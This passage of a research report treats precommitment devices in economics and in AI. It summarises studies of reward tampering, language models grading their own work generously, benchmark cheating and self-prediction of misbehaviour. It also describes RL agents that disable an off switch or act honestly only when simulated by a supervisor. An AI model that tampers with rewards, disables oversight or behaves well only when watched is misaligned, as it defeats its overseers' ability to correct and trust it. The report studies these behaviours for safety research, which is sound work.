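θf′(θ)/f(θ) ≥ −(2 − β)/(1 − β)

for all needs below the level at which the minimum binds. For β = 0.8 the right-hand side is −6, so the density must not fall by more than about 6% for each 1% rise in need. Many common distributions pass, and when temptation is weak almost all of them do. If the density falls more steeply somewhere, the earlier self can gain by also removing a band of options in the middle. People who would have chosen from that band then move to one end of it or the other, and because lower needs are much more common there, most of them move to the end with less spending.

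All this assumes that the two selves agree about what counts as a need and disagree only about how much the future matters. The later self's discretion is useful to the earlier self because she uses it partly for purposes they share. If a fault has replaced an agent's objective, the later self will use its discretion for other purposes, and the earlier self loses little by removing it. So an agent that fears replacement has reason to accept a much stricter device than one that fears impatience, provided the device takes effect only after the replacement. A strict device that also operates while the objective is intact removes useful discretion, just as the ban does.

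### When resisting is itself a cost

In the models so far, a device is useful only if it changes what the agent does. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, describe people who can benefit from one even if they would have resisted anyway. Their example is someone who in the morning wants a vegetarian lunch but knows that a hamburger will tempt her at noon. They give each menu A the value

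U(A) = max[u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where x and y can each be any dish on the menu. The function u ranks dishes as she would if she could commit to one, and v measures how tempting each one is. At lunch she picks the dish with the highest u + v. The cost of self-control is the gap between the temptation value of the most tempting dish and that of the dish she eats.

Suppose the vegetarian dish has u = 10 and v = 0, and the hamburger has u = 4 and v = 3. A menu with only the vegetarian dish is worth 10. If both are on the menu, she still chooses the vegetarian dish, since 10 is more than 4 + 3, but the menu is worth only 7 because resisting the hamburger takes away 3. She would therefore give up as much as 3 to go to a vegetarian restaurant, where she would eat the same meal. If the hamburger's v were 8, she would give in, and the menu would be worth 4, the same as a menu with only the hamburger.

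In this account, her preferences over menus never change, and an observer who saw her choose the vegetarian dish every day might wrongly conclude that she had no use for a device. The account also avoids the question of which self should win. On Strotz's view, removing the hamburger helps the morning self at the expense of the lunchtime self, so it is not a clear improvement. Gul and Pesendorfer treat her as one person, who is better off with the hamburger removed.

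That conclusion depends on treating the craving as a burden on her and not as something she wants. When resisting is so hard that she always gives in, she behaves exactly like Strotz's agent, so her choices can't show which description is right. An agent that resists without effort has no such reason to shrink its menu. For those who find resisting hard, Amador and colleagues show that a minimum-savings rule is still part of the best device.

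### Three trials in the Philippines

Economists have offered people real precommitment devices in three trials on the Philippine island of Mindanao. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin worked with a rural bank to create a savings account whose owner chose a date or a target balance and couldn't withdraw money until she reached it. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one. They surveyed 1,777 current and former clients and randomly assigned about half to be offered the account. A quarter received a visit encouraging them to save in their existing accounts, and the rest heard nothing.

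Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) worked with the same bank to recruit 2,000 smokers, mostly by approaching them in the street. Those who signed a contract paid their own money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. If they failed, the bank gave the money to charity.

In the third trial, John (*When Commitment Fails*, 2018) gave 913 people a free ordinary account and a savings plan for an upcoming expense. She then offered a quarter of them the same kind of locked account that Ashraf and colleagues had used. She offered half of them an account that required fixed payments every week or two and charged clients a penalty, which they set in advance, if they stopped paying.

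| Device | Accepted the offer | Average effect of making the offer | Clients who did not follow through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked savings, first trial | 28% | 411 pesos more saved after a year | 50% never added to the opening deposit |
| Smoking deposit | 11% | 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more passed a test after a year | 66% failed the test at six months |
| Locked savings, third trial | 42% | 148 pesos more saved by the goal date | 79% never added to the opening deposit |
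| Fixed payments with a penalty | 27% | 429 pesos more saved by the goal date | 55% defaulted |

Every offer had a positive average effect. In the first trial, the 411-peso effect (about $8) was roughly 81% of what clients had saved before. It is less clear how much of this was due to the lock. Clients offered the lock saved about 288 pesos more than those who had only been encouraged to save, but that difference could be due to chance. They were also 6 percentage points more likely to raise their savings by at least a fifth. This is better evidence, because the measure is less sensitive to a few large balances and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

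Clients could also get around the lock. Ashraf and colleagues point out that a client with a target amount could borrow the missing sum from a friend for five minutes, unlock the account and repay the friend, though the researchers found no sign that anyone did. Most clients bought a locked box for their coins, and only the bank had the key, but the box was easy to break.

The smoking trial gives the best evidence that an effect can outlast the device. Smokers had recovered or forfeited all their money at six months, and they got only a day or two of warning before the test at twelve months. The offer still raised the quit rate by more than a third. In the control group, between about 9% and 15% had quit, depending on how Giné and colleagues counted people they couldn't test.

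Fear of losing the deposit may not explain most of that increase. In the largest wave of the trial, if everyone without a test result counts as a smoker, 18% of those who signed had quit after a year, compared with 11% of those who refused the contract and 8.5% of the control group. Fewer than a tenth of the people offered the contract signed it, so about two-thirds of the gap between the offered group and the control group came from people who refused and had no deposit to lose. Giné and colleagues suggest that hearing about the contract may have made quitting seem more feasible. The gap in this wave was also small enough that chance could explain part of it.

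John's fixed-payment account raised savings almost three times as much as the locked account. She sees this as consistent with Amador and colleagues' result, since regular payments set a minimum to save in each period, while a lock protects only what the client has chosen to deposit. But most clients who accepted the fixed payments lost money, typically forfeiting 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage. More than half of the defaults came immediately after the account opened, before the client had saved much.

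Most clients either stopped right after the first deposit or completed the plan. Bad luck is a poor explanation for this pattern, because illness or lost income would have interrupted plans at all stages. John thinks clients set their penalties too low because they underestimated their own temptation, like the agent that expected a β of 0.6 and set a penalty too small to deter a later self with a β of 0.5. Among similarly inconsistent people in her data, those who seemed more aware of their inconsistency were less likely to accept the account, but when they did accept, they chose higher penalties and defaulted less.

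John found similar failures in other trials. Only about 20% of people who bet on losing weight won their bets, and only 34% of people who paid in advance for check-ups for high blood pressure attended any. An exception was a trial of work contracts in which the experimenters fixed large stakes and the workers chose cautious targets. A smoker who fails the test may still have smoked less for six months, so a missed target doesn't prove that the contract did harm. But someone who pays a penalty and changes nothing is worse off.

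### Who chooses a device

In theory, people who accept a precommitment device know that they would otherwise lapse. The first Philippine trial offers some support for this. Ashraf and colleagues asked clients to choose between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. Women who were impatient when the earlier payment was immediate, but patient when both payments were in the future, were about 16 percentage points more likely to open the locked account. The effect for men was small and could have been chance, and the evidence for women was not strong either. The account could also protect money from relatives, which is another possible reason for opening one.

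In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) tested the theory more directly with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Members could choose between $80 with no conditions and $80 paid only if they went to the gym at least a set number of times in the next four weeks. Anyone who expected to go often enough could take the unconditional money and go anyway, so choosing the condition makes sense only as a way to influence one's later self. When the target was 8 visits, 64% of members chose the condition, compared with 49% for 12 visits and 32% for 16.

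Carrera and colleagues then offered the same choice in reverse, with the $80 depending on going fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27% and 34% accepted. They report that about half of the members who took a contract to go more often also took one to go less often. A few people may have wanted to exercise less, but no sensible plan for self-control explains both choices. Carrera and colleagues attribute this to errors in judging what unfamiliar contracts are worth, which lead some people to accept almost any contract. They ruled out confusion between the two kinds of contract.

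Carrera and colleagues also measured awareness without using contracts. Suppose a member expects to go 8 times and someone offers her an extra dollar per visit. If she is content with how often she will go, the offer is worth about $8 to her. If she would pay more than that, she must also value the extra visits the money will get her later self to make. By this measure, members placed an average value of between $1.78 and $3.00 a visit on getting their later selves to go more often, so they were partly aware of the problem. The estimated average β was 0.55, while members expected it to be 0.84. But neither the dollar measure nor the estimates of β predicted who would accept a contract.

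Carrera and colleagues showed some gym members their past attendance and told them that people at this gym tended to overestimate how often they would go. This made them less likely to choose contracts to go more often, as one would expect from John's findings, since a person who realizes she may well miss the target also realizes she may lose the $80.

Members randomly assigned to the 12-visit condition made about 3.5 more visits over the four weeks. But Carrera and colleagues estimate that the people who chose the three contracts were worse off by an average of $7.91, $18.69 and $10.51 respectively. Some missed their targets and lost the money, while others put off going and then crammed too many visits into the last few days. A payment for each visit raised attendance by the same amount at less cost. The estimates rely on a model of what exercise is worth to people, and Carrera and colleagues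 don't claim that they hold for other activities or kinds of contract.

A person's willingness to accept a device reveals little about how well she foresees her own behaviour. John's most aware clients tended to turn the device down, and many of Carrera's gym members accepted both a contract to visit more and a contract to visit less. Asking an agent to predict its later choices, then comparing the predictions with what it did, would better show whether it had foreseen its own lapses.

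### Why few people pay to bind themselves

Outside such trials, people buy few devices that only restrict them. Laibson (2015), in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, notes that very few commitment devices have appeared on the market without the direct involvement of behavioural economists or their students. People also lose interest when a device costs money, with some exceptions. In a trial with drinkers that John describes, 49% chose payments that depended on staying sober when the choice was free, and 32% still did when they had to pay for it.

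Laibson's explanation is that devices usually aren't worth much, even to people who understand their own present bias. In his model, someone has a one-hour task. The effort costs her $20 on average, but this varies daily with what else she could do with the hour. Each day of delay costs her $5, and her β is 0.7. Beforehand, she can commit to doing the task on the first day, whatever it costs her then.

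If all amounts between $0 and $40 are equally likely, she will wait for a day when the effort costs less than about $14.70, and will pay about $16 on average, including the cost of delay. Without present bias, she would accept any day below $20 and pay an average of $15. Procrastination therefore costs her only about $1 extra, whereas committing to day one would cost her an average of $5 extra, because the effort averages $20. She is better off staying free to procrastinate, because she can then also wait for a convenient day.

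A device becomes worthwhile when delay costs more. At $15 a day, she can expect to pay about $21.30 without a device, so committing to the first day saves her $1.30. That would not cover the cost of arranging a commitment contract, which Laibson puts at roughly $5, including the time it takes. A cost that high eliminates demand for the contract in most versions of his model, and he calls commitment a "hothouse flower" that survives only under special conditions.

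Partial naivety reduces demand further. If the same person believes her β will be 0.85, she expects to pay about $20.04 without the device, so she thinks the device will save her only 4 cents. An agent that only slightly misjudges itself may therefore refuse even a very cheap device. The high take-up in Carrera's gym study doesn't contradict this, since much of it seems to have come from people misjudging the contracts.

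These benefits are small because the harm is small. The task in Laibson's model gets done eventually, and each delay costs a few dollars. If a single lapse could destroy everything an agent valued, as permanent replacement of its objective could, a device would be worth far more, and a $5 cost would hardly matter. Laibson leaves open how many realistic situations make commitment worth a lot. His result suggests that agents will often have good reason to refuse devices against minor lapses, and that designers who want an agent to use one should keep the burden of using it low.

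### Consenting in advance to treatment

Savers, smokers and gym members mostly keep the same goals but fail to act on them. For people with bipolar disorder, a manic episode can come closer to replacing the goals themselves. Someone who has had several episodes may know that in the next one she will feel well, care about different things and refuse treatment. While she is well, she can write a self-binding directive, which asks clinicians to treat her in a later episode even if she objects then.

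The Netherlands has had a law on such directives since 2008, and its Compulsory Mental Health Care Act has set the rules since January 2020. A patient writes the directive with the clinician responsible for her care, while she can judge her own interests. She describes the circumstances in which she should receive compulsory care and what that care should be. If clinicians later believe those circumstances have arisen, they must get a court's authorization before treating her.

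In a British survey, *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (2021), Gergel, Das and colleagues analysed written answers from 565 people who said they had bipolar disorder. About 82% endorsed the directives, and most of these said their main reason was that illness distorts their thinking and decisions. Another 12% rejected them, some because of practical worries or fears for their human rights, and others because they believed their thinking when unwell was still valid. Respondents gave their views on the idea, and the survey didn't follow anyone through an admission they had resisted, so it can't show how patients would feel about a directive after clinicians had used it against them.

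The people who rejected directives because their thinking was still valid raise the hardest question, which is who may decide that the later self has lost her authority. One possible test is whether she can still understand and weigh her options. This tests her reasoning but not her values, so a person in the early stages of mania might pass by discussing the risks fluently while no longer caring about them. A directive adds a second standard, her own earlier description of how she behaves when ill. Clinicians and judges then have to decide whether that description fits, which is easier than deciding which of two sets of values is really hers. They can still get it wrong, because a person who has only changed her mind about a treatment may behave much as she described.

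A patient who has recovered from earlier episodes knows whether she was glad afterwards that someone had stopped her, which is evidence that Ulysses's crew lacked. If she wasn't glad, she can rewrite the directive. If a change in values were permanent or happening for the first time, there would be no recovered self to consult, and a court would have only the earlier self's word that the later one was mistaken.

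## Whether learning systems tamper, and whether they foresee it

People who sign up for a precommitment device have usually given in before to the temptation it guards against. A learning system would have a similar reason to use one only if it would tamper with its reward and could predict that it would. Researchers have mostly studied these two conditions separately.

### A button that satisfies the agent

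Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained small agents in a grid world where they had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Reaching the goal quickly earned a reward close to 1. To guide the agent there, Metoyer also gave it three artificial needs: to see new views, to pick up objects and to open doors. Each need has a level between 0 and 1, which starts at 0.5, creeps up at every step and drops when the agent does the relevant thing. The agent's total drive, D, is the sum of the three squared levels, so it starts at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. At each step the agent earns the fall in its drive, or loses the rise:

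r_t = D_t − D_{t+1}

Over a whole episode, these rewards add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, so the agent can never earn more than 0.75 from its needs. Metoyer tested whether this cap makes cheating pointless by adding a button that resets all three needs to zero. Pressing it is reward-input tampering, because the reward rule stays the same but its inputs, the need levels, no longer reflect anything the agent has done.

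Agents learned to solve the task in 2 of 80 training runs with the button and 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, fetching a ball from behind a locked door, they succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the button and 20 of 20 without it.

The reward doesn't favour this behaviour. On each of 200 layouts Metoyer checked, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by pressing the button once or twice and still reaching the goal, but the trained agents earned about 0.7. They pressed the button on 6% to 27% of steps, depending on the settings, compared with 14% for an agent choosing at random among its seven actions, so they weren't fixated on it. Their other behaviour was close to random too. One likely reason is that the button kept their needs near zero, so picking up the key relieved almost nothing and they lost the signal that should have led them to the door.

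The hedonistic chess program tampers because that is its best plan by its own standards. Metoyer's agents did badly by theirs, since a lock on the button would have roughly doubled their reward. They couldn't work this out because their learning method adjusts behavior after each batch of experience and doesn't compare plans in advance, so they never had a better plan to protect from a later self.

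A penalty imposed by the designer did work. Metoyer penalized the agent for each press in one of the settings, with 20 runs at each penalty size.

| Cost per press | Runs that solved the task | Typical share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

In a simplified version of the grid, the best plan stops using the button once the penalty per press exceeds about 0.011. With a penalty of 0.01, just below that threshold, the trained agents kept pressing the button and failing the task. A penalty of 0.1 restored the task in every run, contrary to Metoyer's prediction, although the agents learned more slowly than they did without the button, and in 7 of the 20 runs they still pressed it at least once per episode. Because the designer imposed the penalty, the agents couldn't delete it, as they might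 if it were stored in their own code.

### Models that grade their own work

A language model meets a similar temptation if its own assessment of its work determines its reward. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, first state a condition under which tampering is always the best choice. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, one action always produces an observed reward of 1, and no honest action has an expected reward above some limit r_task, which is below 1. If the tampering action is always available, then

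value of tampering now − value of honest work now ≥ 1 − r_task

Tampering forever is worth 1/(1 − γ), the most any plan can earn. An agent that works honestly for one step earns at most r_task for that step and can then do no better than tamper forever. With γ = 0.9 and r_task = 0.6, tampering at once is worth 10 and working honestly first is worth at most 9.6. The gap stays at 0.4 for any γ, so making the agent more patient wouldn't lead it to work honestly first. Such an agent, like the hedonistic program, has no reason to bind itself.

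They then trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing a news article in one sentence. In one version, the reward came from an external score. In another, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the third, the model's own grade was used as the reward.

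When Llama graded its own summaries and the grade was its reward, its reward rose to about 0.95, while its external score stayed near 0.05. With an external reward, it scored about 0.20. Africa and Ting measure grade inflation as the average grade minus the average external score. For summaries, inflation was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and 0.55 when the grade had no effect, so control over the reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of the inflation. The other 0.55 may be partly an artefact, because the external score measures overlap with a reference summary and a good summary can use different words.

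Grade inflation was much lower on film reviews, at about 0.20. Mistral inflated its grades on the arithmetic questions but still answered 75% of them correctly, so a model can tamper without abandoning its task.

### How often current agents try

These experiments made tampering easy. *OWE-Bench* (2026) measured how often agents seek it out during long engineering tasks. It checked 2,912 trials of fourteen models for attempts to raise the score without doing the intended work, such as altering the grading machinery or recovering hidden answers, and found them in 38 trials (1.3%). The model with the highest rate, 5.3%, ranked in the middle of the field, so weakness alone doesn't explain the cheating. Tampering with the grader never raised a score, because the grader ran from its own clean copy of the code. At these rates, most agents would have little reason to bind themselves against tampering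 on an ordinary task, though an agent that runs thousands of tasks could still expect to tamper in some of them.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes an experiment that used invented documents to teach models that a grader preferred one way of writing a loop in code over another. Models previously trained to exploit tests responded more strongly to this supposed preference than the versions without that training. The documents never mentioned the exploits those models had practised, which suggests that the models had picked up a general tendency to please the grader. That would be a change in their objectives, so a model that valued its original objective would have reason to guard against such training.

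In the coding environment studied in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), only models that could predict what a flawed automatic grader would accept visibly cheated. Predicting a grader is a different skill from predicting one's own behaviour, which a model has to do to see the need for a precommitment device.

### Whether models can predict their own behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models can predict their own misbehaviour. They used nine sets of behavioural tests, covering failings such as lying under pressure, cheating on tests, and giving in to a user who is wrong. They measured how often each model misbehaved in different situations, then asked it to predict those rates. Their main measure is the correlation between predicted and actual rates, which is 1 if the predictions perfectly track which situations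 are riskier and 0 if they carry no information about this.

| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation | Correlation for cheating on tests |
|---|---|---|
| The model on itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| The model on itself, given its record in other situations | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| The model on itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| The model on AI agents in general, given the exact questions | 0.28 | 0.38 |
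| Other models on themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| The measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 | 0.89 |

The models could predict something of how AI systems behave in general, but almost nothing of how they themselves differ from others. Given the same record of a model's behaviour, a separate model predicted that behaviour better (0.28) than the model itself did (0.19). The twelve entries included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. Blandfort and Pawar found no significant advantage in self-prediction for these larger models, though their data can't rule out a small one. Training a model on its own record improved some narrow predictions but also changed the behaviour the model was predicting.

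Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about a tenth of the reliably measurable variation in cheating is specific to a model. A model deciding when to bind itself could therefore predict its own cheating well from records of when other models cheat. Those records would not reveal a fault that only it has. They also describe models as they are now, so they may be a poor guide to what a model will do after its objective has been replaced.

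The larger obstacle is bias. From a description alone, models underestimated their own rates by an average of 19 percentage points. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer under pressure from a user. In the earlier tampering example, a device's value to the agent equaled the agent's probability of tampering, up to 0.5. An agent that underestimated a 30% risk by 19 points would therefore value the device at 0.11 instead of 0.30. Asking the same question about AI agents in general removed much of the bias, so a model deciding whether to adopt a device should ask how often a typical agent would need one.

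Even a correct forecast helps only if the agent acts on it. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, in another grid world with a key and a door. They estimated where the model believed it was from its internal activity, and what it valued from its choices. Judged by those estimates, its moves were often worse than the best one available, and the shortfall shrank by a little under half after the model had reasoned about the move. In three failures they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and then walked into it. The economists' sophisticated agent never has this problem, because the theory assumes that it uses whatever it knows. The study examined the model's knowledge of its present situation, however, not its predictions about itself.

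Okcu and colleagues also stopped the model at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move. Its choice typically stopped changing about halfway through, and almost always before a decision appeared in the text. A device that waits for a model to state its intention might therefore act well after the model has settled on a move.

### Whether models have a present bias

A present bias would give a model a predictable reason to lapse, and some early results seem to show one. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked GPT-4o to choose between $1,000 now and various sums after a delay. Its answers fitted a hyperbolic curve better than an exponential one, and this was more pronounced in larger models. Miller and Yampolskiy's agent, which reverses its choices, also discounts hyperbolically.

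Other studies find models that are unusually patient, sometimes incoherently so. *Artificial Finance* (2025) compares estimates of β and δ for seven models with those for people in 53 countries, and the models cluster at the patient end on both. Gemini's median β was 1.13, the opposite of present bias. Four other models had a δ above 1, meaning they would rather receive the same sum later than sooner.

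Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used a standard questionnaire of 27 choices to measure models' discount rate k, where a payment due in t days is worth its amount divided by 1 + kt. The rate was 0.0025 for the small model Qwen3-4B and about 0.013 for people. At these rates, $100 in 60 days would be worth about $87 today to the model and $56 to a typical person.

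This patience disappeared when they varied the delayed sum to find the point where the model would switch. Qwen3-4B's median discount rate rose to 0.018, above the human rate. When it reasoned step by step, it often did not switch at any amount offered, and turned down $620 in a week for $31 today. A larger version playing a heroin user chose to wait 117 days for $54 it could have had immediately, and its explanation was that waiting is good for impulse control.

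Wording also has a strong effect. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, report that two reasoning models chose later payments when the prompt told them to think of the future. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested did not become steadily more willing to wait as the delay got shorter or the reward for waiting grew.

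The questionnaire and the GPT-4o experiment both offer only a choice between money now and money later, so they can't show a preference reversal. Showing one requires a second choice with both payments in the future, like the one Ashraf and colleagues gave their clients. Impatience in the first choice alone may only mean that a person finds the future uncertain. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) explains that such a person prefers to stay flexible, whereas someone with present bias has a use for precommitment. Offering a model a precommitment device would therefore help show whether it has present bias.

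The money in these questions is also hypothetical or someone else's. In *EconEvals* (2025), for instance, the model chooses on behalf of a user, so its answers may reflect financial advice it has read more than what it would do for a reward of its own. So far the evidence suggests unstable preferences more than present bias. Strotz's rule of trusting the choice made in advance doesn't help an agent whose choice depends on the wording of the question.

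### Agents that can rewrite their own values

*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) examines what an agent does with values it is free to edit. The agent, built on Claude Opus 5, improved a program over fifteen sessions. Between sessions it kept only its saved work and an instruction file with a short statement of values. The study tested four such statements, all drawn from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values. They included "openness", which favoured bold changes, and "conservation", which favoured proven methods. One control group had irrelevant text and another had no values.

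In the main experiments, software outside the agent restored the original values before every session, which amounts to an external lock. For one programming-contest problem, Liang and colleagues also let the agent revise its values and keep the revisions. The gap between the best and worst group averages shrank from about 60,000 points to about 20,000.

| Starting values | Average score with values locked | Average score with values open to revision |
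|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |
| No values | 550,220 | 552,375 |

Locking the values raised the contest score by about 15,000 points for agents that started with openness and lowered it by about 25,000 for those that started with conservation. An agent deciding at the start whether to lock its values would therefore have to know which kind it had. When agents revised their value statements, the statements grew to several times their original length and mostly turned into advice about the particular problem. This doesn't contradict the theorem that a realistic agent preserves its objective, because the values were guidance on how to work, and the agent could revise them while still pursuing a higher score. It does show that an agent may not try to protect a written value statement.

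Locking an agent's statement of its goals may not be enough if other parts of the agent can change. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, gave an agent based on GPT-4.1-mini a cautious self-description, then replaced it with a decisive one and let the agent build up memories of users who rewarded speed. Another model rated how decisive the agent's answers were on five risky tasks. The rating rose from 2.0 to 7.0. When Tallam restored the cautious description but left the memories, it fell only to 5.4, so about two-thirds of the change remained. The experiment was small and used a single model as the rater, but it illustrates a problem for devices that protect only the most visible record of an agent's goals.

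### Agents offered a way to commit

Wyse and colleagues' board game comes closer to a choice about self-binding, because pairs of language models could negotiate contracts before the first move. The models agreed to a contract 86% of the time on average. Claude Haiku 4.5, which broke only 1% of its promises when nothing enforced them, agreed least often, at 67%. This fits the idea that reliable agents have less use for enforcement, but one model is weak evidence.

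Signing is also weak evidence that a model distrusts its later self, because the contract binds the partner too. Automatic enforcement mainly helped the player who most needed its partner to keep a promise. When only one player needed help to reach the goal, enforcement raised that player's average score by 68% and made no significant difference to the other's.

A model that tries to bind itself without outside help also needs the means to do so. *Empty Commitments* (2026), a study of agents' promises to users, counts a promise about the future as empty if the agent has no way to carry it out. That depends on the agent's tools and on whether it can act after the conversation ends, schedule later actions, keep a memory or create obligations for others. A model with none of these can resolve never to tamper, but it may not retain that resolution in the next conversation.

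No published experiment appears to have offered a model a device to prevent its own tampering. Proposals such as those in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* mostly concern promises between agents, for example a payment that software makes automatically when certain conditions are met.

Such an experiment could combine existing methods. Researchers could tell a language model that a later stage of its task will include a button like Metoyer's, ask how often it expects to press it, and offer to remove the button if the model gives something up in return. Running identical copies without the offer would show how often the model actually presses the button, and therefore what removing it is worth. The researchers should also offer to remove a harmless button on the same terms, since a model that accepts both offers may, like many of Carrera's gym members, be agreeing to whatever it is offered.

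## Whether training could instil self-binding

An agent that never thinks of binding itself might still learn to do it through reinforcement learning, if blocking its own access to temptations earned more reward than the alternatives.

### What the reward favours

In an example made up for this report, an agent can work honestly, tamper with its reward, or give up 1 unit of reward to block tampering and then work honestly. The observed reward is the number the agent receives. The intended reward is what its designers would have given it if they had seen everything it did.

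| What the agent does | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| Works honestly without a lock | 10 | 10 |
| Buys the lock, then works honestly | 9 | 9 |
| Tampers | 20 | 0 |

Training on the observed reward teaches the agent to tamper, and training on the intended reward teaches it to work honestly without a lock. Using the lock doesn't earn the most under either reward, because an agent that can work honestly without it only loses reward by using it.

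The lock is worth using only if the agent can't rely on itself not to tamper. Suppose that without the lock it tampers with probability q. By the intended reward, going without the lock is worth 10(1 − q), compared with 9 for using it, so the lock is better when q is above 0.1. By the observed reward, going without the lock is worth 10 + 10q, which is always more than 9. Training on the observed reward would therefore steer the agent away from locks, and the more likely it was to tamper, the more observed reward it would gain by avoiding them.

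Even the intended reward may not keep the agent binding itself for long, because the same training also affects its later choice of whether to tamper. Each time the agent tampers and gets 0, its probability q of tampering again falls, and once q is below 0.1 the lock is a waste of money. Binding stays the best choice only if training can't directly teach the agent not to tamper. This could happen if temptations are too rare in training for the agent to learn from them, or if something changes the agent between the two decisions.

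Designers could create that situation on purpose by training an agent to make the first decision and having a frozen copy with a corrupted objective make the later one. If the copy tampers half the time, going without the lock is worth 5 and buying it is worth 9, and training won't make the copy tamper less. The designers could also include copies that tamper only 5% of the time. With those, the agent does better without the lock. If the agent could tell the copies apart, it would learn to buy a lock only when it needed one, rather than whenever one was offered.

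A simpler method would be to reward the agent with a bonus for installing the lock. The bonus would have to exceed 11 for the lock to earn more observed reward than tampering. But an agent could install a fake lock, collect the bonus and still tamper. With a bonus of 12, a working lock would earn the agent 21 and a fake one 31, so the designers would have to test every lock before giving the bonus.

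The intended reward is also hard to obtain, since designers who could always observe it would have little need to worry about tampering. But they may not need to observe it every time. If they catch tampering with probability d and then set the reward to 0, tampering yields 20(1 − d) on average, and honest work yields more once d is above a half. An agent trained this way might still learn to tamper only where nobody checks.

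### Algorithms that learn from their own lapses

Some agents learn to guard against their own later behaviour even though nobody rewards them for it. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) studied agents whose chosen actions are not always carried out, for example because a supervisor overrides them or because the agent has damaged itself. In one of their grid worlds, a bottle of whisky stands on the way to a goal. Drinking it earns a small reward but makes many of the agent's later moves random, so the agent has trouble reaching the goal. In another, a supervisor may stop the agent from moving unless the agent first disables its off switch.

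They compared four learning algorithms, which differ in what they assume about the agent's next action:

- Q-learning values an action by its immediate reward plus the value of the best action that could follow, as if the agent were sure to take it.
- Virtual Sarsa uses the action that the agent's policy would choose next, again as if nothing could alter it.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the action that actually followed.
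- An evolution strategy makes no assumption about single actions. It tries out variations on the whole policy and keeps those that earn the most in total.

| Algorithm | Drinks the whisky | Disables the off switch |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Yes | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Evolution strategy | No | Yes |

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drink the whisky for its small reward and plan as if they could then walk straight to the goal. Langlois and Everitt proved that the two algorithms converge to the policy that would be best if nothing ever altered their actions, provided they try every action in every state often enough. Both algorithms resemble the Mars rover that ignores how badly it would drive if damaged. The other two algorithms learn to avoid the whisky, but they also learn to disable the off switch, because both the whisky and the supervisor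 interfere with their later actions and total reward doesn't show which interference is legitimate.

The designers can separate the two cases by changing what the algorithm records. If they give Q-learning the move the drunk agent chose, instead of the random move it made, the algorithm will treat the stumbling as part of the environment and learn to avoid the bottle. They could still record a supervisor's interruptions as altered actions, which Q-learning ignores. But they would have to know in advance which changes are damage and which are supervision. The method also works only if the alteration depends on the agent's choice in its present situation, not on the rest of its policy.

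In a third test, an agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality. Doing it honestly earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and cheating by exploiting a flaw in the scoring earns 1 more in either place. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first simulates its policy. If the simulated agent cheats, the supervisor aborts the real attempt to cheat, and the agent gets −3.

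Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose reality, cheated in both places and kept getting caught. Empirical Sarsa chose the simulation and cheated there for a reward of 1. It had learned that its later cheating in reality would be aborted, but it had not learned to stop cheating, although stopping would have earned it 2. It resembles the sophisticated agent that hands over its task because it knows it will tamper. The evolution strategy behaved honestly in the simulation and cheated in reality, for a reward of 3. Each algorithm ended up with the same policy in all 100 training runs.

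The evolution strategy learned the sham lock from the earlier example, because training rewarded it for looking restrained to the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt think the two algorithms that got caught are arguably preferable, even though those algorithms received less reward, because their behaviour made the flaw in the scoring obvious.

The agents that learned to avoid the whisky were trained in an environment where drinking it did not change the reward function. If the whisky had made the reward signal read high for the rest of the attempt, the evolution strategy would have learned to drink it. The agents could also get drunk in one attempt and start the next one sober, over 100 million steps of training, whereas an agent whose objective is permanently replaced after training has no next attempt.

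### Teaching a model what kind of agent it is

Language models learn from text as well as from rewards, so a developer could try to teach a model restraint by including descriptions of it in the training text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether what a model reads about AI affects how it behaves. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens of text, and varied only the text about AI. For some models, about 1% of the text consisted of invented articles, stories and lectures in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice and took either the good or the bad option.

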